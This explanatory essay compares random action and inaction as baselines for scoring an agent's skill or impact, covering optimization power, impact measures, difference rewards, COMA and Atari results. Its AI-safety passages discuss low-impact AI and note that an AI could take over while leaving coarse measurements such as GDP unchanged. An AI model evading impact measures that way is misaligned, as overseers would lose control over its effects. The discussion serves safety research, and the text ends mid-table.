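# Choosing the baseline for judging an agent's effects: random action, inaction and their rivals

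## Why measuring an agent's effect needs a baseline

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses what to do based on its preferences, such as a person, a chess program or a warehouse robot. To measure how much an agent achieved or disturbed, an observer has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. That alternative course of events is the baseline. Two possible baselines, having the agent act at random and having it do nothing, produce very different results, though both seem neutral enough to need no justification. The same behaviour can count as a great success against one and a failure against the other.

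An agent's *outputs* are the signals its decision procedure can emit, such as motor commands, text or calls to a software tool. An *actuator*, such as a motor, a network link or a person who follows the agent's instructions, turns outputs into physical effects. An *outcome* is a state of the world that may result. An *option* is one of the alternatives among which we take the agent to be choosing, though people disagree about whether options are outputs or outcomes. The *reference set* is the collection of alternatives, with any weights on them, from which someone builds a baseline.

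A medical example shows why the comparison is unavoidable. Suppose that ten patients in a hundred die after taking a drug. The drug killed those ten if they would all have recovered untreated, but did no harm if they would have died anyway, and the hospital's records look the same in both cases. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) therefore defines the harm an action does relative to a default action, such as giving no treatment. Let U be the utility the patient actually gets and U\* the utility the patient would have got under the default. The harm is the expected value of max(0, U\* − U), given everything known about the action, the circumstances and the result, and the benefit is the expected value of max(0, U − U\*). On average, benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Changing the default from no treatment to the standard drug can change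 both the harm and the benefit, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

David Hume tied causation to counterfactual dependence in 1739, and David Lewis formalized the idea in 1973. Roughly, A causes B if A came first and B fails to happen in a possible world where A does not happen. This works fairly well for a match and a fire, but less well for decisions, because "the agent did not do that" leaves open what it did instead. Neither Hume's nor Lewis's account supplies that alternative, so someone has to choose it. Two reasonable choices are a default action, which *Counterfactual harm* uses, and a random action, which *Causal policy ranking* (2021) uses to score the individual decisions of a trained program. In the second paper, the effect of an action is the total reward the program can expect after taking it, minus the reward it could expect after an action drawn at random in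 the same situation.

### Two jobs for a baseline

People want baselines for two purposes, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion. One is to score skill, by measuring how much better or worse things went, by the agent's own preferences, than they would have gone otherwise. The other is to limit disturbance, by measuring how different the world is from what it would have been. A disturbance score measures the size of a change regardless of whether the change is good or bad, so a cure for malaria can raise it just as an oil spill can.

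The second job comes mostly from work on AI safety. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a general concept of "low impact", so that a powerful AI would not change the world extensively even if its goal were simple or dangerous. The usual method is an impact measure, which penalizes the agent for the difference between the actual world and a baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, illustrate the aim with a puzzle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Producing the strawberries takes formidable skill, but low impact concerns the "nothing else", which is undefined until someone specifies how the world would have gone without the AI's interference. Naiff and Goel therefore ask for a default world, a measure of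 distance from it, and a model that predicts what each action will do. They find fault with every default world they review.

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, suggested reversing the metrics he had devised for keeping an AI's impact small, so that a large deviation from the status quo would indicate a powerful agent. But an asteroid strike is a large deviation too. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) connects impact to power more carefully. It starts from a default probability distribution over outcomes and credits the agent with the smallest disturbance to that distribution that would have done at least as well, in expected utility, as what the agent did. Disturbance beyond that minimum earns no credit, so an asteroid strike would count only if something wanted its results.

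Even so, a baseline can work for measuring skill and fail for penalizing disturbance, or the reverse. Sending random signals to a surgical robot's arm gives a fair zero for skill, since a robot that operates no better than that has shown none. But if a disturbance penalty used the same zero, the robot would be penalized least for injuring the patient about as badly as random signals would have. Inaction has the opposite weakness. If every button on a vending machine delivers food, a hungry pigeon that pecks at the buttons does much better than one that sits still. A score with inaction as its zero would credit the pecking pigeon with skill, although any peck would have worked.

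The consequences of choosing a bad baseline also differ. An observer measuring skill gets a wrong number, whereas a capable agent penalized for departing from the baseline will push the world towards it.

### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

The dispute over random action and inaction grew out of Yudkowsky's (2008) attempt, in *Optimization*, to quantify the power of "a mind or mindlike process" without first settling what intelligence is. He begins with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a car, and an even smaller fraction would make one as good as the Corolla. He measures the power of whatever made the car by the fraction of all possible arrangements that are at least as good, with a smaller fraction indicating more power.

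It needs two inputs: the agent's preference ordering over outcomes, and a measure on the space of outcomes, which for a finite set can be a plain count. Rank the outcomes by the agent's preferences. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the agent achieved. Divide the size of that collection by the size of the whole space. The result is the chance that a random selection would have done as well. Take the reciprocal, then the logarithm to base 2, and the answer is the agent's optimization power in bits:

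OP(x) = log₂ (1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x))

Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

In June 2012, Stuart Armstrong gave an example with eight equally likely states of the world, to which a system assigns utilities from 0 to 7. If the system brings about state 6, two states (6 and 7) are at least as good. That is a quarter of the total, so the system's optimization power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Bringing about state 7 gives 3 bits, because only one state in eight is at least as good. State 4 gives 1 bit, because half the states are at least as good, and state 0, the worst, gives 0 bits.

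The measure depends only on how the states are ranked. If the utility of state 7 rose from 7 to ten trillion, reaching it would still score 3 bits. Zero bits means the worst possible outcome, and a random draw from the eight states averages about 1.1 bits, so scoring one bit in a single trial is no sign of skill. To judge the agent by its score, one has to know what score to expect from chance.

The size of the reference set matters at least as much. Armstrong, crediting the point to another commentator, imagined an agent that must print a non-negative integer and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66 bits for the same easy choice, because there are twice as many digits it could have got wrong.

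*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes its measure in two ways, which use different baselines. One is how unlikely the result would have been "in the absence of optimization", judged by a probability distribution for a world in which nothing is optimizing. The other is how unlikely a random selection from the space of possibilities would be to produce something equally good. Iron ore lying in the ground is an extremely improbable arrangement if its atoms are placed at random, but it is what one would expect if there were no engineers around. A creature that wanted the ore to stay put would therefore score a huge number of bits against random selection, and roughly none against the absence of optimization. The latter score is clearly more sensible, but calculating it requires knowing how probable each outcome would be if nothing were optimizing.

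Yudkowsky noticed that people use another baseline in everyday judgements. They tend to give no credit for solutions that look obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee would never find. They presume a base level of intelligence and measure upward from there, whereas the formal measure starts from a random noise generator. He offered this as one reason why many people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. The programs did worse than an ordinary person at tasks an ordinary person finds easy, so they looked stupid by that baseline, however much better they did than random noise.

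In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong asked, if a one-in-a-million solution is one that would take a million random tries to find, "what exactly is meant by a million random tries?" Eleven years later, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) made the baseline an explicit part of the definition. It posits a default distribution over outcomes, so a score of 2 bits means that the default probability of doing this well was one in four. The distribution may represent our beliefs about what happens if we do not act, or if we take some default action, so we still have to choose the baseline. One commenter pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, that a sensible score should reflect this, and that finding the right default distribution is therefore "the entire problem, basically". That seems right, since calculating the score from a given distribution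 only requires taking a logarithm.

### Absent in what sense?

If we take the phrase "in the absence of optimization" literally, we have to imagine the world without the agent. Armstrong ran into trouble doing this with his own eight states. They are final states of the whole world, so each includes whether the system exists. He called them equally likely on the assumption that the system did not exist, but his claim that the system reaches state 6 is about worlds that contain it, where the other seven states are impossible because the system would prevent them. It is therefore unclear what justifies treating state 0 without the system and state 0 with it as the same state. Calling them the same world apart from the system doesn't resolve this, because state 0 with the system could not occur, and a system with large effects can't be removed while everything else stays the same.

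*The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a master AI whose only act is to write the source code of a second AI, the disciple, and send it down a wire. A random event then usually lets the code through but occasionally erases it. The erasure gives a definite physical meaning to "what if the disciple had never existed?" But we can't usefully measure the disciple's effect by comparing each possible world's probability with the code delivered to its probability with the code erased, and adding up the differences. Any fully specified world either contains the active disciple or does not, so its probability is close to zero in one of the two cases. The differences therefore add up to nearly the maximum of 2 whether the disciple makes a thousand paperclips or dismantles the planet.

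Armstrong proposes to do both jobs by coarse-graining, which means grouping worlds that are alike except for the agent's presence and comparing the probabilities of the groups. He would form the groups using a great many measurements, including the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. This makes the comparison possible, but it adds a choice about how to group the worlds. The groups may combine worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that people would consider the same. He concedes that a disciple could in theory take over the cosmos while leaving GDP much as it was.

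A skill score can avoid part of this, since it needs only a ranking of worlds. It is based on the probability that, without the system, the world would have turned out at least as good by the system's preferences as it actually did. Calculating this doesn't require pairing worlds, but it does require the system to have preferences about worlds in which it is missing. The score therefore goes wrong if the system cares a great deal about its own survival. If a system valued its existence above everything else, it would rank every world without it below the actual one. The probability would be zero, and the system would score infinitely many bits merely because it existed.

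Alex Altair took up the same phrase in a post on the forum LessWrong on 24 November 2012. He was trying to turn Yudkowsky's description into mathematics, and he could do most of it by assuming a well-justified prior over the states of the world that would follow in the absence of the optimizing process. But he could not work out how to construct that prior. He didn't know whether to imagine that the matter making up the agent is gone, that it is present but "not acting", or that the agent never existed. The second option also requires defining a null action, the output that amounts to doing nothing. He thought these questions were more tractable for an AI in a black box than for evolution or a forest fire, both of which he also counted as optimizing processes. He also worried about whether to include the agent in the states of the world at all, since leaving it out makes the formalism inaccurate,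 but including it requires specifying what its absence would look like.

Altair's questions have different answers even in a simple case. Consider a program that controls the gates of a dam. If its computer vanishes, the gates may revert to a mechanical fail-safe. If the computer stays but sends no signals, the gates remain where they were and the water rises behind them. If nobody had ever written the program, human operators would probably be working the gates fairly well. On an uneventful day, the program has averted a flood compared with sending no signals, but has achieved almost nothing compared with never having been written.

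In this case, we have also assumed that we know where the program ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries with their environment, and that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on an arbitrary choice of reference frame. The first claim is enough to complicate baselines, because what happens without the agent depends on where we draw its boundary. If we remove only the program, the operators take over, but if we remove the whole water company, there may be no operators. The choice of boundary isn't arbitrary, though, when we know what the measurement is for. An engineer deciding whether to replace the program has good reason to draw the boundary around the program and leave the company in place.

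Designers of impact measures have mostly used some version of the null action as the baseline. A commenter on Altair's post instead suggested keeping the agent's matter in place and replacing only its output with random noise.

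## Random output as the zero point

The commenter's example was an AI in a sealed box, connected to the outside only by a one-gigabit network link. The link can carry a billion bits in one second, so the AI could send any of 2^(10⁹) signals, a number with about 300 million digits. If we treat every signal as equally probable and work out the future each would lead to, we get a distribution over the worlds that could have been. For a human, the signals would be all the combinations of nerve impulses the brain could send down the spinal cord in a given time.

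Using random output as the baseline avoids most of the questions that had stopped Altair. It doesn't require imagining the world without the box, because the box stays in place and keeps drawing electricity. It also doesn't require choosing a null action, since silence is one of the possible signals and gets the same tiny weight as each of the others.

The commenter then put the idea more formally. An agent is a function, meaning a rule that takes in information and returns a value, and its options are the function's range, the set of values it can return. Suppose we can use some decision theory to work out what would follow from each option. Let EU(o) be the expected utility, by the agent's own preferences, of output o, and let a be the output it actually chooses. With n possible outputs, the score is

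score = EU(a) − (1/n) × Σ EU(o)

where the sum runs over all n outputs. A score of zero means that the agent did as well as noise would have done on average.

Using random output as the zero point gives a more sensible result for the pigeon at the vending machine. Suppose there are ten buttons, each of which delivers a meal worth 1, and the pigeon can also sit still, which is worth 0. The average over the eleven options is 10/11, so pecking a button scores only 1/11, rather than the 1 it would score with inaction as the zero point.

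For the AI in the box, the average has 2^(10⁹) terms, too many to add up, but an observer with a good simulator could estimate it from a few thousand random signals, at least when no rare signal has enormous consequences.

### Why every output gets the same weight

Altair objected that this amounts to a flat prior over the agent's outputs, which needs justification. If we know only that there are n outputs, each should get a weight of 1/n, but we usually know more, such as that the agent is an AI.

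The commenter replied that the weights aren't really probabilities. To make a decision, an agent has to treat each option as something it could do, even though it will do only one. If it weighted its options by how likely it was to choose them, it could end up doing things because it expected to do them. A perfectly accurate forecast would also be useless as a baseline, because it gives the chosen output a probability of 1 and every other output 0. The average then equals the expected utility of what the agent did, so every agent scores zero.

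This is a good reason not to use an accurate forecast. It is a weaker reason to use equal weights, since there are many other ways to weight the options, and equal weights depend on how someone lists the outputs.

### Mennen's correction

Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change its preferences. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore regards any measure of optimization that changes under either operation as very questionable, and notes that Altair ran into this problem in his post. He had considered dividing the rate at which expected utility grows by the absolute value of expected utility, but this ratio changes if we add a constant to the utilities.

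Subtracting the average cancels any constant added to every utility, but doubling every utility still doubles the score. The commenter first suggested dividing the score by the average. Another commenter, Alex Mennen, pointed out that this makes no sense if the average is zero or negative, and suggested dividing by the standard deviation of the options' expected utilities instead.

Suppose an agent has eight outputs worth 0 to 7 and chooses the one worth 6. The average is 3.5, so the raw score is 2.5. The standard deviation is 2.29, so the normalized score is 2.5 / 2.29 = 1.09. If we describe the same preferences with different numbers, only Mennen's version stays put:

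| Utilities of the eight outputs | Raw score of the second-best output | Divided by the average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 100 to 107 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| −5 to 2 | 2.5 | −1.67 | 1.09 |
| 0 to 70, in tens | 25 | 0.71 | 1.09 |

In the third row, dividing by the average gives a good choice a negative score. Using the absolute value of the average would fix the sign, but the score would still depend on the constant we added.

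If the null action is one of the eight outputs and is worth 5, the agent gains only 1 over doing nothing, compared with 2.5 over random output. If the null action were instead the output worth 7, the same choice would count as a loss of 1, even though it beats six of the seven alternatives.

Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, Mennen's score depends on the outputs' utilities as well as their ranking. If the best output's utility rises from 7 to 10 trillion, the normalized score of the agent that chose the second-best output falls from 1.09 to about −0.38, because nearly all of the average now comes from the output it didn't choose. Altair had wanted a measure to be sensitive to such changes because he thought an agent seemed less impressive if it had missed much better outcomes.

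### Separating skill from power

The proposal's main attraction is that it separates skill from physical power. If an injury has cut the nerves to someone's arm, no combination of signals from the brain will raise it. Raising the arm therefore contributes nothing to the average, and the injured person loses no points for failing to do it. The commenter made the same argument about a man in a prison cell, who is less free than other people but no less intelligent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, took a similar view of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who relied on speech-generating equipment and on assistants who could follow his facial cues. His slow and limited output would have badly lowered his score on a conventional intelligence test, but they thought it was no reason to deny his intelligence.

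The raw score only partly adjusts for an agent's circumstances, and Mennen's correction makes much of the remaining adjustment. Suppose the prisoner's actions matter a hundredth as much as a free person's, so that his eight outputs are worth 0 to 0.07. Choosing the second-best output gives him a raw score of 0.025, while a free person who chooses equally well scores 2.5. Dividing each score by the standard deviation of the values of that person's possible outputs gives both of them 1.09.

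If all of someone's outputs lead to the same result, the raw score is zero and the normalized score is zero divided by zero, so neither version can handle this case. This limitation seems reasonable, since we couldn't distinguish a capable person from an incapable one by their effects on the world if neither had any.

Mennen liked the formalization but raised a problem about brain damage. Suppose a stroke leaves someone unable to produce the impulses that would raise an arm, while the nerves and muscles still work. The spinal cord could still carry those impulses, so they count towards the average, and the patient may lose points for never sending them. Two people who are equally unable to move an arm can then get different scores because their injuries are in different places. Mennen considered this undesirable, but the commenter thought it was more or less the point of distinguishing optimization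 power from power in general, since the measure is supposed to ignore only disabilities unrelated to the signals leaving the brain. We could avoid the penalty by drawing the agent's boundary further in to exclude the damaged tissue, but then the score depends on where we draw the boundary, as it did for the program that controls the dam.

### A test for natural selection

Evolution has no network link, so its random output is less obvious. The commenter answered that we choose the range of outputs when we define the agent. If we think of natural selection as producing genomes, we can compare an evolved genome with a random strand of DNA. If we think of it as organizing matter, we can compare an animal with a random clump of matter. Neither comparison is very informative, since almost anything alive would reproduce better than a random clump.

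The commenter then suggested a version that biologists might be able to use. Of all the mutations that occurred in a population over some period, some became fixed, meaning they spread to the whole population, and the rest died out. Biologists would compare the fitness of the actual population with the average fitness of hypothetical populations that had each kept a random subset of the same mutations, with every subset equally likely. Fitness could be as simple as population size.

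For example, suppose three mutations occur in a population of 1,000 animals. If they spread, the first would add 200 animals, the second would remove 100, and the third would have no effect. Eight different subsets of these mutations could spread, and the average population across them is 1,000 + 100 − 50 = 1,050. If selection fixes the first mutation and eliminates the second, the population is 1,200, so selection's score is 150 animals above the average, or about 1.34 standard deviations.

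This test measures how well selection sorted the available mutations, which is much better than comparing a rabbit's rate of reproduction with that of inanimate matter. But the random subset used as the baseline keeps half of the mutations on average. In a large population without selection, chance alone would eliminate nearly all new mutations, because each one starts in a single individual. The test therefore gives selection some credit for removing harmful mutations that would probably have disappeared anyway. A simulation without selection would be a fairer baseline, but its zero point would be the absence of optimization, which random output was supposed to replace.

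### Measures of intelligence that put chance at zero

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) also puts random behaviour at zero in its proposed test of machine intelligence. It tests agents in balanced environments, where rewards can be positive or negative and an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that pays a dollar and one that costs a dollar. Someone who presses them at random breaks even on average. But someone who happens to always press the button that pays makes money without having learned anything, so a score above zero in a single environment may be luck.

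In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), Alexander and Hutter found a way to cancel out this kind of luck. They started from a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which adds up the total reward an agent can expect in every computable environment, giving more weight to simpler ones. If the shortest program that describes an environment is K bits long, the environment's weight is 2^(−K). In the original measure, rewards run from 0 to 1, so no agent can score below zero. Alexander and Hutter let them run from −1 to 1.

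They then gave every environment a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign, and every agent a mirror image that treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. A mirrored agent in a mirrored environment behaves exactly as the original agent would in the original environment, because the two reversals cancel out, but its total reward is the negative of the original's. If each environment has the same weight as its mirror image, then summing over all environments makes the mirrored agent's intelligence the negative of the original's too.

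An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way when the sign of every reward is flipped, so its score must equal its own negative and is therefore zero. This applies to an agent that acts at random and to one that repeats the same action forever, including one that does nothing. Random action and inaction therefore get the same score, even though they may do very differently in any particular environment. A program that played superb chess while ignoring its rewards would also score zero, because for every environment that rewards winning there is an equally weighted one that rewards losing.

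The result depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Alexander and Hutter show how to build a suitable language by requiring every program to begin with a keyword that sets whether its rewards are read normally or in reverse, so that an environment and its mirror image have programs of equal length. In an unsuitable language, by far the simplest environment could be one that gives every agent a reward of 1, whatever it does. Every agent would then get a positive score, including one that acts at random.

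The commenter in the thread argued that an agent could do reliably worse than random only by trying to do badly and having some skill at it. Alexander and Hutter give a similar example of a person who gets every question wrong on a true-false test. This is as hard as getting every question right, so we might conclude that the person knew the answers. They suggest that the signed score and its absolute value are equally valid measures. The signed score measures performance, while the absolute value measures an agent's ability to push rewards consistently in either direction. The commenter's claim about trying is doubtful, since a thermostat wired backwards will do reliably worse than a random one without trying to do anything.

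### Credit within a team

Engineers who train teams of cooperating programs have had to choose between these baselines for practical reasons. Suppose a delivery company has ten robot couriers and rewards each one with the total number of parcels the team delivers. One courier delivers 12 parcels, while the other nine together deliver anywhere from 50 to 150, depending on the day. The courier can learn very little from the total, because most of the variation comes from the other nine.

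David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer addressed this problem with what researchers now call difference rewards. Each agent's reward is the team's actual reward minus the reward the team would have got if that agent had acted differently and the others had acted as they did. The other couriers' good and bad days then cancel out. Wolpert and Tumer had two main answers to what "differently" should mean.

One approach was to use a fixed default. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) defines a "wonderful life utility", which compares the actual result with one where the agent, and whatever parts of the system it affects, are set to a fixed zero state. This is loosely like asking what the world would be worth if the agent had never existed, as in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. But the calculation leaves everything else unchanged. If the agent is a courier, for example, no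 other courier picks up its parcels, as one probably would in reality.

The other answer, the "aristocrat utility", compares the agent's actual action with its average action. If the courier would deliver 8 parcels on average across its possible actions, then it scores 4 for delivering 12. It would score 12 if the default were to deliver nothing.

The courier's best action is the same whichever baseline they choose, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on what the courier does. Anything that improves its own reward also improves the team's. But the choice affects how easily the courier can learn. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the aristocrat utility gives the clearest learning signal of any difference reward, under some approximations. The wonderful life utility is easier to calculate, and its signal, though less clear, is usually far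 better than that of the team's total reward.

### Why the baseline cancels out in training

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that in many applications the right default action is hard to know. Difference rewards also usually require a simulator that can replay the same situation with one agent's action changed. Their method, COMA, instead trains a single network, called a critic, to estimate the total reward that will follow any combination of the agents' actions. To judge one agent's action, COMA takes the critic's estimate for the team's actual actions and subtracts an average of its estimates for every action that agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

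COMA weights each action by the probability that the agent's current policy gives it, rather than weighting all actions equally, so the zero point is the agent's own usual behaviour and rises as the agent improves. An agent that always chose the output worth 6 in the earlier example would score 6 − 6 = 0. COMA's baseline therefore can't measure an agent's skill, but it works for training, where the aim is to identify actions better than the agent's usual ones.

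It works because training by policy gradient doesn't depend, on average, on the baseline. A policy gives each output o a probability π(o), which depends on adjustable parameters. After each trial, the training program adjusts the parameters in proportion to the reward multiplied by ∇log π(o), which is the direction that makes the chosen output more probable. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward changes the average adjustment by minus

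Σ π(o) ∇log π(o) b = b Σ ∇π(o) = b ∇Σ π(o) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇log π(o) = ∇π(o)/π(o) and takes b outside the sum because b is the same for every output. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This holds for each combination of the situation and the other agents' actions, so the baseline can depend on both. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the baseline can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

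Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and that left earns 10 and right earns 11. Let the parameter be the probability of going right. Then ∇log π is +2 when the agent goes right and −2 when it goes left. These are the adjustments under four baselines:

| Baseline | Adjustment after going right | Adjustment after going left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +22 | −20 | +1 |
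| 10, the reward for always going left | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 10.5, the average of the two | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1,000 | −1,978 | +1,980 | +1 |

An agent that earns 11 for going right and 10 for going left makes the same average adjustment with any baseline that doesn't depend on its action. But with no baseline it needs many trials to learn that right is slightly better, and with a baseline of 1,000 it needs far more. If the baseline were 11 for right and 10 for left, every adjustment would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

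The same cancellation lets COMA use an average like the one in the aristocrat utility, which earlier researchers had mostly avoided. An agent's average action depends on its policy, so with other training methods, each change to the policy changes the reward it is learning from, which then changes the policy again. COMA's baseline also changes with the policy, but its expected contribution to the gradient is zero.

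Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, in which a separate program controlled each unit and could see only a short distance. The most relevant comparison was with a method that also used a central critic but subtracted the estimated value of the whole situation, without holding the other units' actions fixed. COMA won more often on average in all four scenarios:

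| Units on each side | COMA, mean wins | Same kind of critic, without the counterfactual baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87% | 83% |
| 5 marines | 81% | 71% |
| 5 wraiths | 82% | 76% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47% | 39% |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every scenario except the one with wraiths, so the evidence for the counterfactual baseline is weaker than the averages suggest. In the last scenario, a simple hand-written strategy of running forward and attacking one enemy at a time won 63% of its battles, well above COMA's average. The units could also choose to do nothing, but none of the rival methods used that action as a baseline, so the win rates don't show whether comparing each unit with an idle one would have worked just as well.

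## How destructive random outputs are

Altair thought random output deserved more exploration as a baseline, but he objected that a capable system's random outputs could be extremely destructive. He therefore didn't see how they could be the "default" or "status quo" against which to measure anything.

Altair illustrated this with a car. Random signals to its controls would make it jerk around and hit things, whereas a car with no capability would sit still. He took the motionless car to be the natural zero. If we use the jerking car as the zero instead, a parked car gets a positive score because it avoids the crashes that random signals would have caused.

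Altair accepted that most outputs might be harmless. But the baseline is an average over all of them, and harmful outputs usually outnumber beneficial ones because breaking something is generally easier than improving it. He also expected the damage to grow with the power of the actuators. Random signals that make a desk lamp flicker could kill people if they were sent to the valves of a chemical plant.

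### The bulldozer reply

The commenter at first thought Altair was imagining a randomly rearranged universe, but later answered his actual objection. In the commenter's view, a car directed by zero intelligence is the same car Altair called dangerous, one whose controls are fiddled with blindly. Keeping the controls still is one choice among many, and it happens to be a good one in a car park.

The commenter also argued that a stupid program running on a computer will never acquire power. Most of its outputs do nothing important unless someone has connected it to a machine like a bulldozer, which engineers have optimized to have large physical effects. Pulling a bulldozer's levers at random will mostly cause destruction, as we should expect when a stupid process operates something that a smart process has refined.

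This reply explains where the damage comes from but doesn't remove it. A program that controls a bulldozer can wreck a house with random outputs, no matter who made the bulldozer powerful. The reply is more convincing as a defence of using random output as a baseline for measuring skill. Someone who leaves the levers alone has done better than someone who pulls them at random, and it seems reasonable to give them a little credit. But it would be strange to give them a hundred times more credit for leaving a bigger bulldozer alone.

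### Doing worse than random

The commenter claimed that doing reliably worse than random takes intent and skill, and doubted that a system with zero intelligence could do better than noise. Altair replied that it absolutely could, and gave the example of the parked car. This example shows that an agent with no skill can do better than random, but not whether such an agent can do worse.

In *Worse Than Random*, a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky had already described an agent that does worse than random through stupidity alone, without trying to fail. It has to open a lock with a four-step combination and 20 numbers at each step, which makes 160,000 combinations. The agent keeps entering 0-0-0-0 even though the lock stays shut, so its chance of ever opening the lock is one in 160,000. Entering 160,000 random combinations gives about a 63% chance of opening it, and trying each combination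 once is certain to work.

An agent that keeps trying 0-0-0-0 does badly only because the combination stays the same. If the combination changed at random every second, repeating 0-0-0-0 would work as well as guessing. Trying every combination in order can also be worse than guessing. Many dials have some tolerance, so 20-45-35 opens a lock set to 22-44-33. Someone who works through the numbers one by one therefore wastes most of their attempts on combinations that are nearly the same. Random guesses will usually open such a lock sooner, and moving through the numbers in steps of five is better still. Yudkowsky concluded that if we know a method does worse than random, we can generally use that knowledge to find a non-random method that does better than random.

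He made an exception for adversaries, whose skill can make you do worse than random. If you play rock-paper-scissors against someone who can predict your moves, you will lose every round, whereas random moves would win a third of them.

Yudkowsky also gave an example in which inaction does worse than random action. If you are standing in a pit of lava, running around at random is better than standing still, though it isn't the best way out. Suppose your current state is worth −100 and the average state is worth −10. Moving to a random state would then improve your situation by 90 on average.

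Programs trained with rewards for doing well have also done worse than random. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) trained five versions of a learning program on 55 Atari 2600 video games. In two of the games, Asteroids and Video Pinball, all five versions scored lower on average than an agent that acted at random. The best version averaged 907 points in Asteroids, compared with 1,527 for random play.

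A more recent example comes from Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports how trained agents scored on levels they had not seen in training. In the game Heist, an agent that always took its highest-rated action averaged about 0.4 points, compared with about 3.2 for random play. The same agent averaged about 2.9 when it chose among its actions with the probabilities it had learned. One plausible explanation is that an agent without randomness can get stuck repeating a useless action, like the agent at the lock.

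The commenter's claim is closer to the truth if we average over many environments. On Alexander and Hutter's measure, for example, an agent that repeats 0-0-0-0 scores zero, as a random one does. In a single environment, though, an agent can do reliably worse than random because its habits happen to suit it badly.

### An agent with a thousand outputs

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible outputs, of which 900 do nothing, 99 reduce value by 10 and one increases it by 10. The average is (−990 + 10) / 1,000 = −0.98, so an agent that does nothing gets a raw score of 0.98. If more powerful actuators make every effect a hundred times larger, doing nothing scores 98. The agent has made the same choice, so Altair's objection is a serious problem for the raw score.

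Dividing by the standard deviation, as Mennen suggested, solves this particular problem. The standard deviation is about 3.01 in the original example and 301 with the stronger actuators, so doing nothing scores 0.33 both times. Yudkowsky's ranking measure also gives the same score in both cases. Of the same 1,000 outputs, 900 do nothing and one does better, so 901 do at least as well as doing nothing. The score is log₂(1,000 / 901), or 0.15 bits.

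But stronger actuators might increase the harm without increasing the benefit. A larger bulldozer can destroy a bigger building by accident, but it may be no better at levelling a small garden. The table shows what happens if only the losses become a hundred times larger, and what happens if harmful outputs become common instead of severe:

| Outputs available | Doing nothing, raw | Best output, raw | Doing nothing, divided by SD | Best output, divided by SD | Doing nothing, bits | Best output, bits |
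|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.98 | 10.98 | 0.33 | 3.65 | 0.15 | 9.97 |
| All effects 100 times larger | 98 | 1,098 | 0.33 | 3.65 | 0.15 | 9.97 |
| Only losses 100 times larger | 98.99 | 108.99 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 9.97 |
| 900 outputs cost 10, 99 do nothing, one gains 10 | 8.99 | 18.99 | 2.95 | 6.23 | 3.32 | 9.97 |

When only the losses grow, doing nothing still scores 0.33 on Mennen's version, but the score for the best output falls from 3.65 to 0.36. The harmful outputs make the standard deviation so large that doing nothing and doing as well as possible score almost the same. Mennen's correction therefore protects against a change in the scale of every effect, but not against a few disastrous outputs.

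The ranking measure depends only on the number of harmful outputs. In the last row, doing nothing beats 900 of the 1,000 alternatives and scores 3.32 bits. That score seems fair if the agent had to work out that it should do nothing, but too generous if it was switched off.

The number of outputs in a trial matters too. The commenter was right that most of the agent's outputs are harmless in the original example, where a single random output has a 90.1% chance of causing no loss. But after 100 random outputs, the chance of no loss is only about 0.003%. Similarly, a car may be fine if its controls jerk once, but almost certainly not if they jerk continually for an hour.

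### Random and constant play in Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues also compared random play with repeating a single action. Their random agent picked one of 18 joystick actions on every frame. Their constant agent held one action for a whole game, which could last up to five minutes, and they reported the best action's score. One of the 18 actions is to leave the joystick centred and the button unpressed, so the constant agent's score is at least as good as the score for doing nothing.

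The table gives the average scores for six games, along with the best of the five trained programs and UCT, a search program that used a copy of the game to try out moves before making them:

| Game | Random | Best constant action | Best trained program | UCT search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey Escape | −18,201.7 | 0 | −8,441.0 | 7,683.3 |
| Tennis | −24.0 | 0 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| Double Dunk | −15.6 | 0 | −13.1 | 24.0 |
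| Boxing | −1.5 | −25.0 | 44.0 | 100.0 |
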